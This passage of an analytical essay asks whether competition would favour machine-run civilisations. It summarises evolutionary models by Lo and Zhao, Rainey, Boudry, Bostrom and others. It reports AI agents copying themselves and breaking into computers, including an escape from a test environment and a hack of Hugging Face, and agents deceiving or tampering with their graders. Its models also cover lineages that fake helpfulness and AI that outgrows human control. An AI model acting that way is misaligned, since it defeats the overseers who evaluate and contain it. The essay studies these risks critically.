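She also thinks that theorists pay too much attention to which ideas people copy and too little to how people create them. Inventors build up hunches about what is likely to work, so new ideas are already biased towards improvement. In her computer model EVOC, simulated agents are never born, never die and have no genes. Their actions still improve, because the agents invent new ones and imitate their neighbours.

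Part of this dispute is about definitions. Gabora requires a protected code, whereas Lewontin requires only that offspring resemble their parents, so by his standard selection can operate alongside learning. In terms of the Price equation, Gabora claims that change within societies is usually far larger than the selection term. This claim is empirical, and it could be true of songs but false of systems of government, because people can learn a song in an afternoon while a ruling class may refuse for generations to copy a rival's constitution.

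Software also fits her description of culture less well than ideas do. A computer can copy a trained AI model without running it, much as a cell copies its genes without expressing them. But developers who retrain the model can save and distribute the new version, so software can also pass on acquired traits.

### How learning weakens selection

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao (2026) put numbers on the difference between learning and selection in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, every individual in a generation chooses one of two actions. The environment then rewards one of the actions at random, and individuals who chose the other have no offspring. If action A pays off with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose A. A lineage in which a fraction f choose A gives up this much growth per generation:

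p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The logarithms are natural ones. Lo and Zhao suppose that p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage suited to the new conditions, while everyone else still behaves as if p were 0.4 and loses about 0.081 in logarithmic growth per generation. They compare three ways in which the population could adapt:

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed, so the population adapts only as the suited lineage outgrows the other.
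- In Lamarckian evolution, members of the unsuited lineage also learn, and each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap and passes on the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, they also try out variants of their behaviour before learning. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and the lineage keeps the best.

The population needs about 145 generations to cut its lost growth to 1% of the original level by the Darwinian route, 22 by the Lamarckian route, and 6.2 by the agent-directed route with one variant per generation. The agent-directed route takes 3.9 generations with ten variants per generation.

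In the model, selection weakens as the unsuited lineage learns, because the growth gap between the two lineages closes. With Lo and Zhao's figures, the suited lineage would take over completely under Darwinian evolution, but under Lamarckian evolution its share would typically rise from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000. The behaviour still spreads to nearly everyone in the Lamarckian case, because the unsuited lineage learns it.

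This result depends on learners aiming for the right target. Lo and Zhao also consider learners who aim for the wrong one. These learners settle there quickly and their disadvantage never disappears, so selection eventually replaces them. If the learners in the example settled at 0.55 instead of 0.6, the suited lineage would need roughly 1,700 generations to reach half the population, compared with about 114 if nobody learned.

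A human-centred civilisation could be in the same position if it copied everything else useful from its rivals but kept the human veto. If the veto put it at only a slight disadvantage, replacement might take so long that other changes would happen first.

In Harris's model of self-designing AI, a program's skill at designing its successors can matter more than its present performance. Harris measures a program's prospects by its lineage exponent, the average growth factor of its line of descent over the very long run. Suppose one program doubles its numbers once, after which its descendants only replace themselves, while another program and all its descendants grow by 10% each generation. The second line is larger by the eighth generation. Similarly, a civilisation whose machines governed very well could still lose if they designed poor replacements.

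### Ten competitors

Chance is a further problem, because there are few civilisations. The Australian statistician Patrick Moran devised a simple model that shows how much this matters. Suppose there are N civilisations, and one of them is machine-run. In each round, one civilisation reproduces and one dies, so the total never changes. Fitter civilisations are more likely to reproduce, in proportion to their fitness, but all are equally likely to die. Offspring copy their parents exactly, and nobody switches type. If the machine-run civilisation has fitness r and the others have fitness 1, the probability that machine-run civilisations eventually fill every place is:

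(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

When r is exactly 1, the probability is 1/N.

| Fitness of the newcomer (r) | Takeover among 10 | Takeover among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | Practically zero |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 15% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

In a population of 1,000, a 10% advantage makes a newcomer about 90 times as likely to take over as it would be by luck alone. In a population of ten, the same advantage raises the chance only from 10% to 15%, and a newcomer that is 10% worse still takes over 6% of the time. Even a civilisation twice as fit as its rivals fails half the time, because it may die before it has spread. Takeover by luck is also slow. When a newcomer with no advantage does fill all ten places, it takes 90 rounds on average.

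After one failure, another civilisation might hand power to machines later, and civilisations might also hand it back to people. If switches in either direction were rare and equally likely, a world of ten civilisations would be machine-run about 70% of the time if machines gave a 10% advantage, and almost always if they gave a twofold one. If nobody could switch back, the world would eventually become machine-run even if machines gave no advantage. The cause would then be irreversibility, which some writers on loss of control fear for other reasons, and selection would contribute little.

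The Moran model probably exaggerates the role of luck. It treats each civilisation as a single unit that lives or dies as a whole, whereas real ones can lose a province and recover. If civilisations mostly grow and shrink gradually, one that keeps growing faster than the others will usually come to dominate, even when there are only a few competitors. The model fits better if sudden events, such as nuclear war or internal collapse, decide which civilisations survive.

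### What sorting can do

Defenders of the argument can answer many of these objections by giving selection a smaller role. Engineers design the machines, and governments decide how much authority to give them. Selection only has to determine which existing civilisations prevail, a process known as sorting, and doesn't have to create machine-run civilisations through thousands of small mutations. Boudry and Friederich themselves grant that Lewontin's conditions hold even when intelligent designers supply the variation.

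Sorting also needs few generations. If five of ten civilisations became machine-run and the other five then collapsed, only machine-run civilisations would remain after a single round. In the Moran model, too, starting from five of ten instead of one greatly raises the chance of takeover, to 62% with a 10% advantage and 97% with a twofold advantage.

So the main conclusion, that machine-run civilisations would come to prevail, could hold without the kind of cumulative evolution that produced the eye. Civilisations would still have to remain different for long enough, which learning from one another might prevent, and the machine-run ones would need an advantage large enough to outweigh luck.

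Sorting does not support some other claims about the winners. Cumulative adaptation, the gradual building of complex traits over many rounds, can produce an animal in which almost every organ serves survival. Sorting can only keep the best of what someone has already made. Sorting alone is no reason to expect the winning machines to have a finely tuned drive for power, unless engineers put one there or it arose in training. Bostrom's future without hobbies or complete minds would likewise need either many rounds of competition or engineers who stripped those things out.

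With few competitors, it's also hard to tell which trait caused a civilisation to win. Suppose the largest power is the first to let machines govern, and it then absorbs its neighbours. Machine rule will have spread, but perhaps only because that power had a large population and plenty of energy, and it might even have slowed the expansion. Biologists can separate the effects of traits because they occur in many combinations across thousands of individuals, but among ten civilisations most combinations never occur.

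A biologist can usually assume that an elaborate organ in a wild animal does something useful, because it has survived a very long series of trials, but nobody can assume this about a form of government that has never been tried.

### Domesticated and feral machines

Boudry and Friederich use the idea of foresight mainly to challenge Hendrycks's claim that competition will make AI systems selfish. Their model is the domestication of animals. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders because they produce large changes by choosing which animals reproduce. Dog breeders often chose meek and obedient animals, and either killed dogs that attacked people or stopped those dogs from breeding. This process met all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced something close to the opposite of selfishness.

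A population is domesticated, in this sense, if people control its reproduction, and it becomes feral if it escapes that control. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. They do not think domestication guarantees safety, because some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Competition between breeders might still lead to results that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer this objection with the history of aviation and nuclear power. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would erode safety, but both industries became safer because customers cared about accidents, regulators set standards and courts awarded damages. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand. The comparison is weaker still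 for rival civilisations, because airlines compete under laws that they did not write and cannot easily ignore, while a civilisation at war may have no regulator above it.

In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a safely contained example of an ecosystem scenario. Both parasites and parasites of those parasites evolved in it.

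Müller and his co-authors think current research is moving towards ecosystem conditions. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the system tests the results. In a longer version of his published commentary, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose the tests, so this is still breeding. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is and whether breeding is safe in the meantime.

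The first difficulty with comparing AI development to breeding is that AI has many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it, and users may select for traits that the developer avoided, such as the ability to evade filters. Müller and colleagues think this is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers bred dogs and crops without a central plan, and that varied preferences make it less likely that every system will end up with the same dangerous trait. On this view, harm would come from the breeders' intentions, as it does with cigarettes. He may be right about the cause, but that does little to reduce the danger if the breeders are hostile states that all want the same military abilities.

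Müller and colleagues also argue that farm animals are a misleading comparison. Farmers selected cattle for milk, which did not make the cattle harder to control. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can act only on the board, so the comparison gives little evidence about a system with access to bank accounts and other computers.

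In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true, but adds that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also doubts that today's models deceive people in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if it fools birds, but he sees no comparable benefit to a deployed model from misleading a user.

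Harris's results suggest how such a benefit could arise under human control. The people who allocate computing power in his model are breeders in Boudry's sense. If a program can gain more resources by deceiving its evaluators than its ability alone would earn, evolution favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of using human judgement. This would remove one opportunity for deception, though much of what people want from a government is hard to turn into such a task.

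As evidence that the danger is close, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to do so. They say that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but that the behaviour could lead to an ecosystem. A reader of Boudry's essay raised a similar case, in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. To be feral in the Darwinian sense, an escaped system would also need copies that differ, persist and compete without anyone choosing among them. But such escapes show that people can lose control over where a system runs, and they need that control to limit its reproduction.

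Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone defines a measurable boundary. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks.

Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long arms race, like the one with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He admits that our ancestors are an awkward exception, since they drove several species of large animals to extinction. That contest, between an intelligent species with tools and animals with neither, is closer to what people fear from AI than ordinary parasitism is. Boudry replies that feral machines would have to compete with domesticated ones working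 for us.

Obedient horses helped some states conquer others without ever governing a state, and obedient AI systems could do the same for a human-centred civilisation. Domestication would end if machines came to decide which machines to build. Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind evolution would follow even then, because intelligent machines would have good reason to plan their own development.

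### Whether machines would want to expand

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives another reason to doubt that machines would behave like evolved competitors. Living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. An animal spits out a bitter berry because ancestors that ate poisonous fruit tended to die. Its dislike of the taste protects it before the poison can harm it. Heylighen argues that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have no comparable need to maintain themselves. They produce things for people and take their goals from users' requests, so he concludes that they have no urge of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

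If this is right, a machine-run civilisation might have no desire to grow. It might keep itself running, maintain its archives and leave its neighbours alone. Machines, at least those built like today's systems, would then have no motive for the selfishness Hendrycks fears.

But a civilisation can expand without a desire to do so. Lewontin's faster-growing bacteria outnumber the others without wanting to. A government could also instruct its AI systems to increase output or secure territory, and they could keep following that instruction after officials had lost the ability to change it. If several civilisations became machine-run and only one had left its machines with an order to expand, sorting would favour that one, even though none of its machines had evolved a drive of any kind.

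## The case that people and machines would evolve together

The arguments so far mostly treat people and machines as two parties, one of which ends up in charge of a civilisation. Some biologists and economists start instead from how the two depend on each other. People increasingly run their societies with machines, and machines need people to build, power and repair them. If neither can manage alone, selection may act on the combination.

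### How separate organisms became one

The idea comes from the study of major evolutionary transitions, in which organisms that once reproduced independently became parts of a larger one. The standard example is the complex cell, the kind that makes up animals, plants and fungi. It began as two free-living microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, whose association was probably loose at first and perhaps hostile. Eventually one lived inside the other and they reproduced together. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes.

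A transition of this kind requires more than close cooperation. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, selection must come to act mainly on the whole, and the parts must lose the capacity to reproduce independently. This makes it hard to explain how such a transition starts, because selection can't act on wholes until there are wholes that reproduce.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) proposes that outside conditions can keep partners together before they have their own means of doing so, and describes an experiment to illustrate this. Researchers put two strains of the same bacterium, one glowing red and one green, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells, started two new wells from each, and discarded the rest. When they picked the wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over all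 of them after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells closest to an even mixture, the mixtures survived. This rule made each pair of strains succeed or fail as a unit, although the strains had no means of staying together at the start. Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold, and expects that partners kept under one for long enough would evolve their own ways of staying together.

### AI as a partner

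Law or custom could provide a scaffold for people and AI. In Rainey's example, everyone must own an AI device, and parents must copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Each child and device would then form a pair that resembled the parents and their devices, and selection could act on the pairs. He notes that something similar already happens when parents hand down phones with their apps and data.

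This would work only if the inheritance were fairly strict. A young adult would probably replace a parent's outdated assistant with a better one, just as people replace phones now. If most people did this, successful assistants would spread between families, and each pair of person and assistant would stop resembling the parent's pair.

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg later considered an AI that doesn't reproduce. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion piece excerpted on Deric Bownds's blog, they imagine a diffuse system embedded in institutions around the world, which learns from people and shapes them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) says people might provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub. It lists early signs, including AI's influence on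 people's choice of partner, career opportunities and access to education. Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

A single worldwide system would have no rivals of its own kind, so there could be no selection among such systems. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, largely accepts this. He thinks a lasting AI network could change which people thrive, but that the combination of people and AI would not be a full evolutionary individual unless it reproduced. It might reproduce if AI systems formed lineages of their own and allied with people, or if children inherited AI from their parents.

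The same paper addresses an obvious difference between AI and the ancestor of the mitochondrion, which is that people made AI. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces its own future partner. His nearest biological precedent is a group of cancers that pass between animals, including one in dogs and one in Tasmanian devils. Each began as an animal's own cells and now evolves as a separate lineage, though it harms its hosts instead of joining them. Rainey argues that people could overlook such a partner because it first appears as a tool.

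His example of a business is the most relevant to civilisations. Like Patel, he thinks AI could let firms copy themselves, but in his example they would still need people. If a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and decision rules were stored in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit staff there. Markets would then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the system.

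The proposal remains speculative. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey sets out how a transition could be recognised but does not predict one. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, says it is still unclear how people and replicating AI lineages would come under this kind of selection. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, says that even if people and AI evolved together as a unit, that unit would need further organisation to count as a single mind.

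Becoming partners with machines would not keep people in charge either. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is calmer, and points out that in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy but more complex and stable forms of life resulted. That is reassuring about the whole, but we can infer little from it about how the parts would fare.

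### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion by verbal argument alone. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen wanted one that included two simple ideas. The first is that people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least initially, and most people don't want ruthless assistants. The second is that people can manage AI systems as employers manage staff, by rewarding good work and no longer investing in systems that shirk.

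Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, provide a model that can represent both ideas. They begin with Butler's claim that machines' dependence on people would make them treat people kindly, and point out that dependence alone is not enough. If helpful machines make people richer, and people then support all machines equally, unhelpful machines get the same support without using resources to help. Helpfulness can spread only if it brings some advantage that unhelpful rivals don't share.

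### Helping people as insurance

The individuals in the model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as copies from one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and lasts three months to a year. In each generation, an aligned instance uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to produce more instances. "Aligned" describes only an instance's behaviour, not its motives.

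Instances of one lineage share software and data centres, so a single failure can hit them all. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. After such a shock, people may restore some of the instances, and they can favour those that have been helpful. The model uses these symbols:

- p is the probability of a shock in any one generation.
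- c is the share of its resources that an aligned instance spends on people.
- m is the number of successors that a self-directed instance produces in a normal generation. An aligned instance produces m(1 − c).
- s is targeting accuracy, the probability that people restore an aligned instance after a shock. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s = 1 means perfect targeting and s = 0.5 means that people don't discriminate at all.
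- r is 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities.
- h_H is human restoration capacity, the number of successors an instance has after a shock if people restore it.
- h_A is autonomous restoration capacity, the number it has without any human help.
- f is the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned.

Each generation's growth multiplies the last, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

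p log[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f r h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − f c)]

The first term covers shocks and the second covers normal generations. A higher f raises the first and lowers the second.

In one example, a shock has a 2% chance of occurring each generation and helping people reduces an instance's growth factor by 10%, with m = 1.5, h_H = 1, perfect targeting and no autonomous restoration. A wholly self-directed lineage grows by 50% per generation until the first shock destroys it. A wholly aligned lineage survives shocks at full size but grows by only 35% in normal generations. If a fifth of the instances are aligned, the lineage grows by 47% in normal generations and keeps a fifth of its instances after a shock. Its long-run growth averages 41% per generation, compared with 34% for the wholly aligned lineage. Helping people therefore acts as a hedge, slowing growth in normal generations but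 protecting the lineage against rare shocks.

The best value of f, when people do nothing except restore instances after shocks, is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the hedge. Lo and Zhao call the second "leakage", because it reflects help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third "substitution", because it reflects the lineage's ability to restore itself. With the same 2% risk and 10% cost, the formula gives these results:

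| Targeting accuracy (s) | Autonomous relative to human restoration (h_A/h_H) | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share (f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0.109 | 3.7% |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0.163 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |

Selection favours some alignment only if targeting accuracy is above this threshold:

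s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

For a given accuracy, the ratio h_A/h_H must also stay below this one:

h_max = r p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the example, even if the lineage can't restore itself at all, people must identify the right instances more than 85.5% of the time for alignment to hold. Even if people always identify the right instances, alignment disappears once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

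Under this formula, more reliable data centres mean a smaller p, and so less reason to have helped people. The result also depends on instances of the same lineage acting independently, so that some are aligned while others are not. Lo and Zhao show that if they all act alike, selection favours either full alignment or none. With perfect targeting and the same risk and cost, full alignment then survives only if autonomous restoration is below about 0.6% of human restoration, instead of a fifth. Copies of the same software may well act alike, so this is a serious weakness of the hedge.

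### Rewards and penalties

The model treats Cowen's first idea as a reward in normal times. People give an instance they favour extra resources worth a fraction B of its normal output. If rB is at least c, helping people is an advantage even in a normal generation, and selection favours full alignment. With 95% accuracy and a c of 10%, a reward of about 11% is enough. This is encouraging because customers already pay more for systems that serve them better. But the reward has to go to systems that benefit people, and a system can please its user without benefiting people.

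Lo and Zhao also consider a penalty close to Cowen's second idea, in which people limit the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed. A lineage can respond by helping people, merely appearing to help, or copying itself where nobody is checking. In one example, helping uses 10% of output, appearing to help uses 15%, unchecked copying uses 20%, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Helping is then the most successful strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's successors. A smaller penalty doesn't deter selfish behaviour, while a larger one falls so heavily on misjudged helpful instances that pretending to help becomes more successful.

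Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI, involving about 1,200 agents, as evidence that AI systems evade checks. The agents spent much of the test working out how their grading system operated, deceiving it or interfering with it. Roughly 700 agents also joined in the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How the insurance can fail

If all that people do for a lineage is restore instances after shocks, the lineage may do better to insure itself. In the example with 95% accuracy, spending 1% of resources on helping people brings 0.09 extra successors per instance after a shock. If spending the same 1% on its own backups brings more than that, selection favours backups alone. The switch is abrupt, and the lineage still spends about 1.5% of its resources on insurance, but none of it on people.

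Alignment can also disappear because human help is spread across too many AIs. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's share of that help shrinks as the AI population grows, while its ability to restore itself stays the same. If autonomous restoration starts at 1% of human restoration and accuracy is 95%, alignment disappears once the AI population has grown about thirteenfold. The loss is permanent if that population can keep growing without human help. This limit applies when engineers have to repair machines individually, but not when one software patch can restore every copy of a program.

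The third problem is that checking which systems deserve help takes effort, while people who don't check may still benefit from better AI. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target their help and those who give it indiscriminately, and assume that children inherit the habit. If everyone benefits equally, people who target have fewer descendants and their habit dies out. In the 2% and 10% example, at least 71% of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any alignment. Targeting can persist once the share of people doing it passes some critical level, but only if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves.

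The free-rider problem is real, but an inherited habit is a poor model of how people would evaluate AI. Governments can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, and a company that buys a harmful system bears much of the loss itself. These arrangements can change within a few years and don't depend on some kinds of people having more children than others.

Alignment could also fade slowly. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens when penalties end but people still favour helpful instances. In three cases, the aligned share typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to settle near its long-run level, which is at least several centuries. If people also stop favouring helpful instances, the decline is much faster. With a 5% cost of helping and 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of a fully aligned type to its self-directed rivals would fall to about 8% of its initial value within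 one human generation.

### Whether people would survive

Selection among AI lineages favours whatever alignment serves the lineages best, which may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, the aligned share must eventually exceed:

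f_req = β₋ / (β₊ + β₋)

Here β₊ is the benefit from a unit of aligned activity and β₋ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equal, more than half of AI activity must be aligned. In the example, restoration alone can keep at most 20% of activity aligned, so a unit of aligned activity would have to help people more than four times as much as a unit of self-directed activity harmed them.

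Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values at random from ranges they considered illustrative. The aligned share was high enough in only 2.4% of the combinations, but adding a reward of 20% in normal times raised this to 36.4%. These figures depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival. For example, nobody has a record of shocks from which to estimate p.

Butler's argument is stronger where machines can't restore themselves at all. If harmful AI reduces the human population, fewer people remain to repair the machines, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. The harm then eases and people recover. Under the model's assumptions, such an AI population can't drive humanity to extinction, even if it provides too little help for people to thrive.

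When AI can recover and grow without people, luck may decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could provide more help after shocks, which strengthened alignment and let the human population grow further. People prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. Lo and Zhao compare two runs with identical starting conditions. In the run where people flourished, five shocks struck during the first human generation, holding back the AI population while the human one grew. In the run where people declined towards zero, only one shock struck during that generation.

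### When institutions no longer need people

In Lo and Zhao's model, people have influence because machines need them after a failure. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of influence in the economy, culture and government together.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interests. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is indirect and comes from institutions' reliance on human work and thought, as when governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of output and consumer spending for about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for one another. They argue that people easily underestimate this indirect influence because nobody has seen a society without it. Past regimes did terrible things to their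 people but still relied on them, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

In their account of culture, competition between societies helped protect people, because customs that badly harmed the communities practising them tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others. This protection was far from perfect, but it limited how harmful a lasting custom could be. If AI systems could spread and maintain an ideology without human believers, the ideology could survive even if it ruined the people around it. Communities would still compete, but competition would no longer remove what was bad for people.

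Losses in one area could speed up losses in another. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

Cowen's complaint applies to this argument too, since it is made in words rather than as a formal model, and the lack of historical examples makes it hard to test. Lo and Zhao model one part of it. In their model, people can keep up skills that work without AI, but doing so reduces their population growth, and the skills matter only when AI fails. The share of people who keep them settles at the chance of such a failure in a human generation divided by the reduction in growth. If the chance is 3% and the reduction is 30%, one person in ten keeps the skills. As AI becomes more reliable, that share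 falls towards zero, and people lose the ability to control AI without anyone having to decide to give it up.

### From AI lineages to whole societies

Lo and Zhao's model can't show which societies would prevail, because it has competing AI lineages but only one human population, without borders, trade or war. It also assumes that aligned AI helps people and self-directed AI harms them, so it can't be evidence that societies with aligned AI grow faster.

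The model is more relevant to the earlier point that an AI system can spread through a country's ministries and still weaken the country. The lineages that spread fastest might be those that spent least on citizens. A rival might then overtake the weakened country, but if the same lineages spread in the rival country too, neither would gain an advantage.

States might solve the free-rider problem better than individuals, because a state that pays for careful evaluation keeps much of the benefit within its borders. But that benefit comes over many generations, and contests between a few large powers may not last that long. In the worked example, a wholly self-directed lineage grows about 2% faster per generation than one that is a fifth aligned, until a shock destroys it. The chance of a shock is 2% in each generation, so the lineage has an 82% chance of lasting ten generations. A country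 that relied on such machines would probably get through a short war or arms race without a shock, and might absorb the more careful country in that time.

The biologists' proposal has a similar gap. Like Boudry and Friederich, Rainey doubts that human societies reproduce the way beehives do. One society can expand and replace another, but he regards this as "largely an ecological process", like the replacement of red squirrels by grey ones in parts of Britain. Such replacement is still enough for sorting, so societies that combined people and machines well could prevail without becoming evolutionary individuals.

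Such a society could be human-centred or machine-run. Mutual dependence gives each partner a reason to keep the other alive, but it doesn't determine which one makes the decisions. Lo and Zhao measure human success by population. Mitochondria do very well by that measure because they live in nearly every complex cell, even though the nucleus controls them.

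## The case that competition can be stopped or restrained

The arguments so far mostly depend on continued competition between civilisations. If some power or agreement could end that competition, or change what it rewards, a civilisation could keep the human veto even if that slowed its growth somewhat.

### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom considers two ways to avert the futures he fears, in which leisure or whole minds disappear. The first is to prevent the more competitive kinds of agent from arising. Engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy it. But minds change as they learn, and modules that are harmless on their own might behave unexpectedly together. A society could rule this out only by banning experiment and reorganisation altogether, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. The ban would also come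 too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply.

The second way is to change which traits succeed. Laws and institutions partly determine this, so Bostrom denies that such a policy would mean propping up the weak. He prefers taxes and subsidies to bans, because a tax on outsourcing would still allow it where it was most valuable. The same method could protect the human veto. Suppose the veto slows a civilisation's growth by half a percentage point a year. A levy that slowed the growth of machine-run civilisations by the same amount would cancel their advantage.

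Bostrom doubts that people could protect what they value by paying for it themselves. Powerful competitors might steal their property or influence the laws that protect it, and their descendants might not share their values. They would also face a free-rider problem. Even if a million people wanted complete minds to exist in the distant future, each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so most would spend their money on something else.

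Bostrom thinks that only a singleton, a single power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run, because a state that taxed only its own citizens would fall behind its rivals. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. It could leave most of life alone and intervene only when a development threatened its basic laws.

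This definition is so broad that any arrangement that reliably restrains every power counts as a singleton, which makes the claim that only a singleton can do so almost true by definition. The assumption that a civilisation can't protect its way of life without restraining the others is more debatable.

Bostrom also describes how conflict itself might produce a singleton. Advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Rival coalitions would then bid for members, and some less efficient agents could get good terms from the side that went on to win. Plants and animals can't make such bargains, but advanced agents might, so competition between civilisations need not end with the less efficient dying out. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful, risky and indirect way to get a result that people could reach by agreement.

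### World government

Assadi treats protection without a singleton as a separate possibility. He defines an evolutionary future as one that competition makes persistently and significantly different from anything the leading powers would have chosen. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen, and so does competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election. An evolutionary future need not be bad. Assadi argues that any of three conditions might prevent one, the first of which is world government.

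A world government would have a monopoly on force, so it could ban practices that would otherwise win out. Assadi cites the long growth in the scale of human societies, from foraging bands to empires to a world economy dominated by one or a few superpowers, as evidence that one might arise. But he points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

National elites might create a world government by consent. Assadi notes that they already think alike on some questions, and that many countries have similar rules on human cloning. But existing global bodies generally can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it can't make the country stop. A new religion or ideology might succeed where these bodies have not. In the year 600, someone wondering who would control the Middle East and North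 Africa in the future might have considered only the Byzantine and Persian empires, and missed the rise of Islam.

The other route is conquest, perhaps by a country that had outgrown the rest. Assadi suggests that an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution might take some country from 15% of world output to, say, 95%. That would be a much larger change than Britain's. On his figures, Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same increase would take a country from 15% to only about 76%.

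Even a 95% share of economic output might not be enough for one country to conquer the rest. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. But if one country had a reliable missile shield, it could make conquest possible without a great advantage in wealth.

Assadi mainly doubts how long a world government would last. Even a million years of rule would be only a tiny part of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable, and competition would resume among the government's successors once it broke up.

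### Agreements between rivals

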